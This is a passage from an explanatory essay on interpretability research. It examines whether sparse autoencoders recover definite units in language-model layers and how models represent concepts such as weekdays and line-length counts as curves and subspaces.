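Large dictionaries cannot meet the strictest versions of the condition. Among 40,000 directions in a 4,000-dimensional space, at least one pair must overlap by about 0.015, so the guarantee of a unique decomposition can cover at most 33 active atoms. Many combinations of 50 active atoms may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

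A more serious limitation is that the condition assumes the dictionary has already been chosen. The six atoms for colours and shapes are perpendicular, so they satisfy the limit of 0.33 for K = 2. Among the nine atoms, "blue square" and "blue circle" overlap by 0.5, but only one atom is active in each picture, so K = 1 and the limit is 1. Both dictionaries therefore meet the condition and give every picture a unique decomposition, but the two decompositions are different.

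### Angles depend on the coordinates

The uniqueness condition relies on angles between directions, and a network's behaviour does not determine these angles. Suppose a layer represents "text in Arabic" along (1, 0) and "legal document" along (0, 1). We can replace every activation vector (x, y) with (x + y, y) and have the next layer first subtract the second number from the first, which restores (x, y). The network's outputs stay the same for every input, but the direction for "legal document" is now (1, 1), so the angle between the two directions has changed from 90 degrees to 45 (a cosine similarity of 0.71).

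Hu and colleagues point out that the rest of the network can undo any invertible linear change of coordinates in this way. These changes include rotations, which preserve angles, as well as stretching and shearing, which do not. The number of active features stays the same, since an Arabic contract is still a sum of the same two features. But an SAE might learn different atoms, because it minimises squared distances, which the new coordinates distort.

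This argument shows only that behaviour does not determine the angles, not that there is no fact about them. A trained network has one particular set of coordinates, and its design may include steps that depend on them. For example, many transformers rescale each activation vector according to its length before using it, so undoing a stretch would require a step that the original design lacks.

Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring overlap differently. They use an atomic inner product, which *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, an earlier paper from the same group, had introduced. If the columns of a matrix D are the atoms, the overlap between atoms dᵢ and dⱼ is

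dᵢᵀ (DDᵀ)⁻¹ dⱼ

This number stays the same under every invertible change of coordinates. In the example, the atomic inner product makes (1, 0) and (1, 1) perpendicular again, but it would do the same for any set of independent directions with as many atoms as dimensions. The measure can therefore help choose between dictionaries only when they have more atoms than dimensions.

### What changes when the SAE is larger

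In Anthropic's early work on SAEs, one atom was active for base64 text. In a larger SAE, three atoms replaced it, one for letters in base64, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII, a standard code for characters. Researchers call this feature splitting. It doesn't necessarily show that units lack a determinate identity, since a network could have one unit for base64 and others for its varieties, and SAEs of different sizes could detect units at different levels of generality. Splitting can also occur when a concept's activation vectors lie along a curve and each atom covers a stretch of it.

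Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, makes it harder to tell whether two SAEs share an atom. In the earlier example, the "dog" atom stayed inactive for greyhounds because they had their own atom. Given ten dogs, three of them greyhounds, it may be active for only seven. A larger SAE may also have an atom for poodles, and its "dog" atom may then be inactive for those too. The two "dog" atoms could point in almost the same direction but be active for different sets of dogs. They would then be the same unit if atoms are matched by direction, but not if they are matched by the inputs that activate them.

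Leask and colleagues systematically studied the effect of SAE size. They call a list of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is no alternative list, nothing is missing and no unit divides into others. They compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the number of atoms each time from 768 to 98,304, along with two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

SAE stitching inserts atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the new atom supplies information the smaller SAE had missed. If the reconstruction gets worse, the atom usually repeats something the smaller SAE already had, so the reconstruction now includes it twice. Atoms with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller GPT-2 SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close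 counterpart in the smallest. One of these was active for the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, and no size stood out as large enough. Reconstruction error fell with every doubling in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active atoms only rose from 35 to about 44. Some atoms in the larger SAEs also resembled several atoms in a smaller one, as an atom for "blue square" resembles atoms for "blue" and "square".

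Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second SAE, or meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first. The meta-SAE represented each of the 49,152 atoms with about four meta-atoms from a dictionary of 2,304. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-atoms for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The atom for rugby broke down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words beginning with R. A language model given only the descriptions of an atom's meta-atoms picked the right atom from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

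This is good evidence that many atoms have related directions, but weaker evidence that the network builds its concept of Einstein from these parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the atoms' directions, and the rest could include much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists. The experiment also did not test whether changing the "German" part changes what the model writes about him. The meta-atoms themselves depend on the size chosen for the meta-SAE, so they could be compounds too.

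Leask and colleagues say they don't know whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Their results are still strong evidence against the idea that making SAEs larger will eventually produce a single correct list of units. They recommend choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task.

### Disagreement between training runs

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. The atoms reported from a single run therefore depend partly on its random starting weights.

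Different runs could still be finding different parts of one finite list of units. Suppose a layer had a million units and each SAE found 100,000 of them at random. Two runs would then have only about 10,000 units in common, a tenth of what each had found. One run might have atoms for breeds of dog where another had atoms for breeds of cat. If this explanation is right, new atoms should become rarer as researchers combine more runs, and a finite list would be much less plausible if they never did.

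SAEs might also disagree because they are poor at finding units that exist. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, most types of SAE had this problem on artificial data. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports both redundancy in SAEs, where duplicate atoms make the count of units too high, and hidden polysemanticity, where an atom with two meanings makes it too low.

### Concepts as sets of data points

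Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of data points, a definition that would satisfy Quine. The concept "dog" is the set of activation vectors for inputs about dogs, and what an atom has learned is the set of vectors on which it is active. Several atoms can also form a unit, whose set contains the vectors on which all of them are active.

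How well a network has learned a concept then depends on how closely the unit's set matches the concept's set. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three grades of match. In detection, the unit's set covers the whole concept but may include much else. In separation, it also excludes everything else in the observed data. Approximation extends this to points outside the observed data, which matters if researchers want to trust the unit on new kinds of input.

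Under this definition, an atom splits when its set is roughly the union of several smaller sets that hardly overlap. Absorption occurs when part of a narrower concept, such as "greyhound", falls outside the set of the atom for the broader concept.

It also gives a reason to prefer six atoms to nine in the coloured-shape example. The SAE with six atoms has units for fifteen concepts, because each atom and each colour-shape pair is a unit. The SAE with nine atoms has units for only nine, since no two of its atoms are ever active together. We can see this difference without knowing how the layer was built.

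Zhang and colleagues think one human concept may correspond to several units, and one unit to several concepts. They arrange these matches in a lattice that runs from general concepts, such as "blue", to specific ones, such as "blue square".

The drawback, as in Quine's example, is that the definition would count "has a heart" and "has kidneys" as one concept if the same inputs always involved both, even if the network used them differently. The sets also depend on the data. Two atoms that are active on exactly the same encyclopedia articles might differ on computer code, so researchers could count one unit using only the articles and two after adding code.

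### Representational atoms

Hu and colleagues make the most direct recent case for definite units. They define representational atoms by three conditions: every activation vector is a weighted sum of atoms, at most K atoms are active at once, and any two atoms overlap only slightly, as measured by the atomic inner product. None of these conditions concerns meaning, so an atom could satisfy the definition without matching any human concept.

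Hu and colleagues use two scores to measure how nearly a dictionary meets the definition. Fidelity is the share of the variance in the activation vectors that the reconstruction explains. Stability is based on a relaxed form of the uniqueness condition, because a few badly overlapping pairs of atoms would make almost any large dictionary fail the strict form. For a given percentage q, K_q is the number of active atoms that q per cent of inputs do not exceed, and μ_q is the overlap that q per cent of pairs do not exceed. Stability is the highest q for which μ_q is below 1/(2K_q − 1).

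Suppose 90 per cent of inputs activate at most 10 atoms and 90 per cent of pairs overlap by at most 0.04. The limit on overlap is 1/19, or 0.053, so the dictionary passes at 90 per cent. If the figures at 99 per cent are 15 atoms and 0.06, the limit is 1/29, or 0.034, and the dictionary fails. Its stability is therefore between 90 and 99 per cent.

Neurons had high fidelity but low stability, while existing SAEs were generally more stable and less faithful. Hu and colleagues designed a new SAE, BiJumpReLU, which sets an atom's intensity to zero unless it is above a positive threshold or below a negative one. When atoms overlap only slightly, interference gives inactive atoms small false readings, but active atoms have larger readings, so a threshold can separate them. Hu and colleagues prove that an SAE of this kind with the right weights would recover the atoms exactly. The proof assumes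 that the atoms exist, and it doesn't show that training will find those weights.

For Gemma 2 2B on text from Wikipedia, the averages over six layers were as follows.

| Type of SAE | Fidelity (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| TopK, 50 active atoms | 88.7 | 39.3 |
| TopK, 20 active atoms | 79.6 | 84.9 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 |

The tests covered eight pairs of a model and a dataset, including four language models and two image generators. BiJumpReLU had the highest average stability and fidelity in all eight. With few active atoms, its stability was always above 98 per cent and its fidelity ranged from 85.5 to 97.3 per cent.

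But Hu and colleagues calculate "stability" from a single dictionary, to measure whether its atoms are distinguishable from one another. It does not measure whether the same atoms return when someone trains the SAE again. Two dictionaries can both be perfectly stable in this sense and share no atoms. In a two-dimensional layer, one run might learn the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might learn (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Each pair is perpendicular and rebuilds every vector, so both runs would score 100 per cent for fidelity and stability.

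The six-atom and nine-atom dictionaries for coloured shapes would both score 100 per cent too, so a high score doesn't identify the right list. The pressure to be sparse may even favour the wrong one. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number of active atoms in the TopK SAE from 50 to 20, its stability more than doubled, but an SAE can also manage with fewer active atoms by learning one for each combination.

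A percentage also hides many exceptions. The Gemma 2 2B dictionary has about 221,000 atoms, which form some 24 billion pairs. At a stability of 99.8 per cent, about 50 million pairs may still overlap too much. These pairs probably matter most for counting, since two atoms that overlap closely might really be a single unit.

Another problem is that the proofs assume every atom has length one under the atomic inner product. This is true when there are as many atoms as dimensions. When there are more atoms, the average squared length is the number of dimensions divided by the number of atoms, or about 1/96 here. Unless the overlaps are corrected for length, they shrink too, making the condition easier to meet. This would affect every type of SAE in the comparison, so it doesn't by itself explain why BiJumpReLU came first.

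Hu and colleagues also tested whether stable atoms have clearer meanings. They sampled ten atoms from each SAE in each setting, and up to ten inputs that activated each atom. An atom's monosemanticity score was the share of its inputs in the largest group with a specific meaning in common, so an atom scored 0.8 if eight of its ten inputs were about footwear. People judged the images and checked a language model's judgments of the text. Across 40 combinations of a model, a dataset and a type of SAE, the rank correlation between stability and monosemanticity was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the combinations were in the same order on both scores.

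Sampling inputs at random is a stricter test than reading only the top passages. But the correlation compares whole SAEs rather than individual atoms, and SAEs could score better on both measures simply because they have fewer active atoms. Monosemanticity can't be used to choose between competing lists either, because an atom for blue squares has as clear a meaning as an atom for blue.

### The match with human semantic primitives

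Even if a layer had a definite list of units, they might not be the units that people use. Hu and colleagues compared their atoms with HowNet, a database in which experts describe word meanings using a fixed stock of semantic primitives, called sememes. The sememes include "morning", "bacteria" and "capital", and each applies to a set of entries. The comparison used 2,135 sememes and three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B).

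For each sememe, they looked through all the layers for the atom whose set of entries matched best. They scored the match by F1, which combines precision (the share of the atom's entries that belong to the sememe) with recall (the share of the sememe's entries that activate the atom):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An atom that is active on ten entries, seven of which are among a sememe's thirty, has a precision of 0.7, a recall of 0.23 and an F1 of 0.35. These scores are close to the averages for the best single atoms, which in Gemma 2 2B had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.23. A typical best atom was therefore active mostly on the sememe's entries but missed about three-quarters of them.

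Only about 1 per cent of sememes matched a single atom almost completely. Most needed more than six atoms, and the average was between 54 and 62, depending on the model. Combining atoms raised the average F1 in Gemma 2 2B from 0.31 to 0.81. The sememe for "day" needed 166 atoms, while the one for Malawi needed only two. Those two covered all eight of the Malawi sememe's entries and "kwacha", the country's currency, which HowNet had left out.

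Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer-grained than human concepts and that combinations of atoms make up the larger concepts. They combined atoms by taking the union of their sets, so an entry counted as a match if it activated any of the chosen atoms. "Greyhound", "poodle" and other breeds together cover "dog" in this way, which Zhang and colleagues call feature splitting. Combining "blue" with "square" is different because both parts have to be present.

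A union of many small sets can cover almost any larger set. The search could choose up to 800 atoms for each sememe from a shortlist of as many as 4,000, and at least half of each atom's entries had to belong to the sememe. Hu and colleagues checked that combinations spread over more layers did not score systematically higher, but a better control would run the same search on arbitrary groups of entries. If those groups also reached an F1 of 0.8, the result would be little evidence that the atoms match human concepts.

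The SAEs for this comparison also had more atoms than entries to learn from. Each SAE for Gemma 2 2B had about 147,000 atoms, and HowNet supplied about 123,000 English entries. An SAE with one atom for each entry would have perfect fidelity and stability without revealing any structure. The researchers avoided this extreme case by excluding atoms active on only one entry, but small clusters of entries could produce the same pattern. Larger sememes would then need more atoms simply because they have more entries, and Hu and colleagues did find that they need more.

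Even across all layers, these SAEs seldom had a single atom for a concept that experts consider basic. Some of the mismatch comes from errors and omissions in HowNet, which Hu and colleagues found by hand. But missing entries could hardly explain why the best atoms cover only about a quarter of a typical sememe.

### What the results allow together

The high scores for representational atoms are consistent with the disagreements between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries with one another, as did Leask and colleagues. Hu and colleagues instead compared each dictionary with a fixed standard, which many dictionaries for the same layer could meet. They used about 221,000 atoms for Gemma 2 2B in one experiment and 147,000 in another, and both dictionaries scored well, although on different data.

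The number of units also depends on whether an atom's positive and negative activations are counted separately. A BiJumpReLU atom can be active positively on some inputs and negatively on others, and the two groups of inputs may have different meanings. When Hu and colleagues searched for combinations of atoms to match each sememe, they treated the two groups as separate candidates. An atom of this kind is one direction but could be two concept units, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether to count it as one or two.

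The results are compatible with a definite list of units that current SAEs recover badly. They are equally compatible with several good lists at different levels of detail, in which case the number of units would depend on the level chosen. There may also be no definite list at any level, with each SAE dividing the space in its own way. The best way to distinguish these possibilities is to train BiJumpReLU SAEs with several seeds and sizes and check which atoms recur. Agreement between the SAEs would remove much of the current evidence that the units lack definite identities, but it could come from the method rather than the network.

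Some units may match across SAEs even if others do not. Leask and colleagues found an atom in the 1,536-atom SAE that had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to an atom in the 768-atom SAE, and both were active on the same inputs. They also found an atom for "make sure", which the smaller SAE lacked, and compound atoms, such as one for "Einstein", which a different dictionary might split. A researcher could therefore be justified in matching a unit across two SAEs without being able to say how many units the layer has.

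## Concepts represented as continuous regions and curves

Two SAEs can also produce different sets of atoms because each divides something continuous. If a layer arranges hues around a ring, one SAE might cover the ring with six atoms and another with twenty, and neither number would be a property of the layer. Such a ring would also contradict simplicity, as the earlier example of red and orange showed.

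### Conceptual spaces

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed a theory of this kind for human concepts in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). In his account, people compare things along quality dimensions, such as temperature, weight, pitch and hue. Some dimensions belong together in a domain, as hue and brightness do in the domain of colour, because a colour can't have a hue without also having a brightness. A property such as "red" is a region of one domain, and a concept such as "apple" combines regions from several, including colour, shape and taste.

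Gärdenfors proposes that natural properties correspond to convex regions. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points, so if two shades are red, any shade between them is red too. The property "red or green, but nothing in between" is not convex, and few languages would need a word for it. The centre of a region is the prototype, and things farther from it are less typical.

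Sharp categories can arise in a continuous space if each point belongs to its nearest prototype. With prototypes at 5 degrees for "cold", 20 for "warm" and 35 for "hot", the boundaries fall at 12.5 and 27.5 degrees. A temperature of 12.4 is then cold and one of 12.6 is warm, although the scale has no gap there. The same rule works in any number of dimensions. A point x is closer to prototype p than to prototype q exactly when

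x · (p − q) > (|p|² − |q|²) / 2

This rule compares a weighted sum of the entries of x with a fixed threshold, so it has the same form as a linear probe. A probe could therefore separate "cold" from "warm" perfectly whether the network had a unit for each concept or only a continuous scale.

Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, cite Gärdenfors as a forerunner of their view of networks. Their example is the concept "tree", which covers saplings and redwoods, birches and pines, green leaves and bare branches. Interpretability researchers usually call the structure that represents such a concept a manifold, meaning a smooth curve or surface on which the activation vectors for related inputs lie. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, admit that the word is "partly convention" and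 "partly hope", because researchers don't yet know whether real activation vectors meet the mathematical definition.

### Days on a circle

The best-known example in language models comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). Engels and colleagues count a two-dimensional pattern as a single feature if it is irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be reducible because they could be two independent features. Dog breeds could be reducible because each breed could have its own direction and never occur with another. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other. On a circle of radius 1, if the first coordinate is 0.6, the second can only be 0.8 or −0.8.

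They then grouped SAE atoms that pointed in similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. The days and months did the same in Mistral 7B, a larger language model.

To test whether models use these circles, the researchers asked questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then moved the activation vector for the starting day to another day's ideal position on the circle and replaced everything else in the vector with its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the other day. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle,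 Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

The test supports a causal role for the circle on these questions, but a model can have a circle without being able to use it this way. GPT-2 has one but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly.

Positions between the days of the week seem to have a meaning, even though ordinary text seldom produces them. The seven days formed tight clusters with nothing between them, like a discrete list, but Mistral's vector for Monday moved towards Sunday when the text said "very early on Monday" and towards Tuesday when it said "very late on Monday". In GPT-2, the groups of atoms usually had a further dimension for intensity, represented by the radius of the circle. "Monday" would then have both an intensity and an angle, so it would not be simple.

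### Straight lines through the circle

Steering usually moves an activation vector in a straight line, which is a problem when the representation is a circle. In the earlier example of seven days evenly spaced on a circle, suppose the radius is 1 and the network uses the angle to determine the day. A researcher wants to change Monday to Friday gradually and expects to pass Wednesday halfway.

The shorter arc from Monday to Friday goes backwards through the weekend and covers three steps, or 154 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between the two days is cos 77°, or 0.22, from the centre, at an angle halfway between Saturday and Sunday.

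| Share of the way from Monday to Friday | Distance from the centre | Nearest day by angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Monday |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | Monday |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | Sunday |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | Sunday and Saturday equally |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | Saturday |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | Friday |
| 1 | 1 | Friday |

The line never comes near Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. Angles are also less reliable close to the centre, since an error of 0.1 in the activation vector can change the angle by up to 27 degrees at the midpoint but only 6 degrees on the circle. The problem almost disappears between neighbouring days, because the midpoint of Wednesday and Thursday is 0.90 of the radius from the centre.

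A single steering vector also can't represent "four days later". Subtracting Monday's vector from Friday's gives a vector that turns Monday into Friday exactly. Adding the same vector to Tuesday should give Saturday, but the result has a length of 1.32 and an angle closest to Thursday. Moving every day forward by four requires a rotation, which adding a fixed vector can't produce.

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a small demonstration with a network trained to predict the next picture of a car driving between two hills. The network's activation vectors for different positions of the car form a curve. When the researchers moved a vector along this curve, the car moved smoothly up and down the hill in the predicted pictures. Moving the vector in a straight line instead garbled the pictures or made the car jump to another position where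 the line crossed the curve.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar contrast in language models and also runs the test in reverse. The researchers chose a smooth path through a model's possible outputs, for example from one weekday to the next, and searched for changes to the activation vectors that would produce it. They then measured how closely the resulting activation path followed the curve on which the model's ordinary activation vectors lie, with 1 as a perfect score. The paths scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42, 0.32 and 0.23 for straight lines. This is stronger evidence than successfully steering along a curve the researchers had already drawn, because the search used only the outputs. For ages, however, the path still differed substantially from the curve.

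### A curve for counting characters

The Jacobian lens showed no numbers while Claude was deciding where to break lines, but a study of an older model suggests that Claude may represent the character count in a different form. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line in text with a fixed maximum line width.

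The model's activation vectors, averaged for each count from 1 to 150 characters since the last line break, lay along a twisting curve. Describing 95 per cent of the variation in these 150 averages took six dimensions, so the count was not represented along a single direction, even though a linear probe could predict it very accurately (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect).

Two interventions showed that the model uses this six-dimensional space. Deleting it greatly increased prediction errors at line breaks but had little effect elsewhere. In the other test, the line so far had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". The researchers subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model started a new line, even when they edited only the six dimensions.

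A curve has two advantages over a single direction here. With evenly spaced positions along one direction, the intensity for 150 characters would be 150 times the intensity for one, and such a range is hard to use because transformers rescale their activation vectors. A single direction also makes it hard to compare the count with the width of the line. An attention head compares two vectors by a dot product, and if each vector is a single number, the dot product is their product. A line with 45 characters out of 50 gives 2,250, and a line with 60 out of 120 gives 7,200, although the first is nearly full and the second is half empty. If both numbers are angles on a circle, the dot product is the cosine of the difference between them, which is largest when they match. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one curve against the other so that the dot product is largest shortly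 before the line is full. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate of the space left.

The same representation also has a discrete description. Gurnee and colleagues found ten atoms that cover the curve. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time, and their relative intensities give the position between them. They regard the atoms and the curve as two valid descriptions of one object, but prefer the curve for explaining the calculation because describing every interaction between atoms adds what they call a "complexity tax". However, they could draw the curve only because they already knew which quantity to look for.

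Character counts are discrete whole numbers, but their representation is continuous. Probes trained to identify the exact count were typically wrong by about five characters, so the representation does not fully distinguish all 150 values.

### When the shape is not the calculation

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents months in a circle but works out "six months after August" by adding in base 10. It gets 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than rotating August halfway round the circle. It does the addition with the same mechanism that it uses for other sums. That mechanism also uses circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 4 and 14 have the same position.

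The experiments by Engels and colleagues are compatible with this. Moving the starting month around its circle would change the answer under either method, because the model has to read the starting month from somewhere. Their intervention shows that the circle encodes the starting month, but not what the model does with it next.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making the circles more regular would make the same model better at such questions. The original model correctly answered 36.3 per cent of 1,074 questions, some of which had offsets of several years. Fine-tuning it to place the starting month and the offset at ideal positions on the arithmetic circles, without training it on the answers, raised its accuracy to 73.3 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers gave about the same accuracy, 71.9 per cent.

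However, when they copied the improved positions into the original model, its accuracy reached only 37.3 per cent. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement, so training towards the circles had evidently changed something else that mattered more. The training also used more information about the task than it might appear, since the ideal positions encode which month and offset each question contains.

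They repeated the fine-tuning for line breaks, with a helix as the target. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. Training toward the correct geometry therefore helps, but the curve does not capture everything the model needs for the task.

### How an SAE divides up a manifold

An SAE can represent the circle of days in more than one way. It could use four atoms pointing east, north, west and south, since intensities in the basic version can't be negative. Every day would then combine at most two atoms, with an average total intensity of about 1.27. Or it could learn one atom for each day, used alone at intensity 1. Both represent the days exactly, but the sparsity penalty is lower with seven atoms. For a vector halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, the seven-atom SAE can use the atoms for those two days, each at intensity 0.55.

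Bhalla and colleagues call the first solution capture, because a small fixed group of atoms spans the whole manifold. They call the second tiling, because each atom covers its own stretch of the manifold. Tiling can take the form of shattering, where different stretches use almost entirely different atoms, or dilution, where the active atoms overlap from one stretch to the next and there are more of them than the manifold's dimensions require.

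The researchers tested SAEs on artificial data that mixed 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when they could use about four atoms at once. With fewer atoms, the manifolds shattered, and with more, they became diluted.

The team trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and checked how many atoms it took to reconstruct the manifolds for concepts such as days, colours and temperatures. On average, accuracy kept improving as the number of atoms rose well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupies, which is the sign of dilution. On the manifold for years, some atoms were active for years ending in a particular digit, and others for the years of one decade.

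This makes individual labels misleading even when they are accurate. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one atom on the temperature manifold is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another has a label about extreme heat, but neither label mentions a scale. The problem is worse for a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". Goodfire lists 23 atoms that help to rebuild this curve, with labels such as 'Words beginning with "Hor"' and "Human evolutionary history", and a reader would be unlikely to guess from the list that the atoms have rhyme in common.

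Tiling would also explain two of the problems with SAEs described earlier. Two training runs could tile the same manifold differently, so their atoms would disagree. Steering with one atom would push the activation vector off the curve, as moving in a straight line from Monday to Friday does. These explanations are plausible, but Bhalla and colleagues mostly studied concepts chosen because they vary continuously. It is still unknown how much of the disagreement between SAEs comes from manifolds.

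If atoms tile a manifold, researchers can try to recover it by grouping those atoms. Bhalla and colleagues grouped atoms that were active together more or less often than their overall frequencies would predict. This recovered the manifolds for temperature and colour, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping atoms by similar direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked poorly in this comparison. Bhalla and colleagues regard any such regrouping as a workaround, because many atoms help represent several things at once.

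### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose changing the unit instead. Their block-sparse featurizers resemble SAEs, but they arrange the directions of the dictionary in blocks and switch whole blocks on or off. If block g contains the directions D_g and has the list of intensities z_g, the reconstruction is

â = Σ D_g z_g

where the sum runs over the active blocks. In the simplest version, these are the k blocks for which z_g is longest. The intensities can be negative, so a block can reach every point in its subspace (the plane, or higher-dimensional equivalent, that its directions span).

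A block with two directions could represent all seven days of the week. The length of its coordinate vector z would measure how strongly a day is present, and the angle would indicate which day. For example, Tuesday could be z = (0.62, 0.78), and a weaker Tuesday would be z = (0.31, 0.39). The two directions have no individual meaning, because rotating them within the plane and adjusting z would give the same reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore treat the subspace as the basic unit.

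On artificial data that combined several known manifolds, blocks explained 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in each manifold's contribution, against 53 per cent for a TopK SAE. An existing method that also used multidimensional units, but assumed that only one was active at a time, explained 38 per cent. The researchers generated the data from the same assumption behind their own method, so the result shows that the method works when that assumption is true.

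InceptionV1, an older image classifier, was a better-understood test case. Earlier researchers had found neurons in it that each detect curves in a narrow range of orientations, and SAE atoms that cover most of the orientations the neurons miss. A single block covered all orientations. As the curve in the image turned through a full circle, one component of the block's activity went round once, another twice and a third three times. These components accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the block's variance, respectively. The component that goes round twice has the same value when the curve is turned by 180 degrees, which explains why some of the neurons respond to a curve in both positions.

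Fel and colleagues make the broadest claim, inferring that most concepts in DINOv3, a large vision model, are multidimensional. Given blocks of 16 dimensions, the featurizer effectively used only two to four per block on average. Blocks of two to four dimensions also required the fewest bits to describe an activation vector to a given accuracy. Much of the reduction comes from using fewer bits to identify which blocks are active. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes 78 bits, compared with 239 for choosing 30 separate atoms out of 3,000.

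The figure of two to four is a stable rank, which is the total squared intensity in a block divided by the amount along the strongest direction. A perfect circle scores 2, but so does a block with shares of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, which uses five dimensions. The method may also exaggerate how many concepts are multidimensional. It limits the number of active blocks but not the number of dimensions used within each one, so training favours filling an active block's remaining dimensions with anything that tends to occur at the same time. The fact that the average stayed near three when there was room for 16 is more informative.

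The researchers rendered twelve 3D models under a moving sun and found one block that tracked the amount of light and another that tracked the shadows, regardless of the object. Because this evidence was correlational, they ran a causal test in SDXL, an image generator. Setting a block for "pretzel" to different positions during generation produced pretzels with different twists. They presented these images as examples and did not measure how often such steering succeeds or whether it works better than steering with SAE atoms.

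Most of the researchers work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools and also took part in the studies by Bhalla, Feucht, Todd and their colleagues. The circle of days came from a group at MIT and the character count from Anthropic, so the case for curved representations doesn't depend on Goodfire. The case for block-sparse featurizers still depends on the company's work, and no one appears to have tested them independently yet. Fel and colleagues suspect that applying blocks directly to language or video would be a mistake, because the structure there may be hierarchical or unfold over time.

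### Whether curves refute the linear view

Someone who believes that networks represent concepts as directions can reply that a circle consists of two directions. Any point on it is

cos θ × d₁ + sin θ × d₂

which is a weighted sum, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. This is correct, but it saves the hypothesis by giving up the idea that each direction carries a concept. In the week example, d₁ could be Monday's direction, and then d₂ would lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. Rotating both gives an equally good pair. Changing the amount of d₁ alone also moves the vector off the circle, so the two can't vary independently as "text in Arabic" and "legal document" can.

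A second reply is that "linear" never meant one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in that each lies within a low-dimensional linear subspace, but non-linear in that the subspace has more than one dimension. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, calls subspaces the most general type of linear unit, yet discusses circular representations of days and months under non-linear units. On a broad definition, a representation is linear if the contributions of different features add up and each grows in proportion to the feature's intensity. A circle of days that expands as the intensity rises would satisfy this definition.

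The broad definition is reasonable, and it largely fits additive mixtures of manifolds, the model that Bhalla, Fel and their colleagues rely on. But it needs a limit on the number of dimensions. A layer's whole activation space is a linear subspace of itself, so without a limit every representation would count as linear. The definition also doesn't help someone who wants to read a concept from a single intensity.

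One reply is that a subspace can also be counted as a unit. A network could have one subspace for days, one for months and one for the orientation of curves, and each could be active or inactive. The criterion of irreducibility helps to count these units. The curve block in InceptionV1 has three main components, but by this criterion they belong to one unit because they all depend on the same angle and so aren't independent. For example, cos 2θ always equals 2 cos² θ − 1.

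Real data meet the criterion only partly, so Engels and colleagues had to replace it with two scores. Researchers must still decide how dependent two features must be to count as one. A tree's height and species are related, for example, but they are different properties. Researchers also choose the block size, and a featurizer with three-dimensional blocks has to split any feature that needs six dimensions. Moving from directions to subspaces therefore doesn't resolve the doubts about determinate identity.

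### What can still be discrete

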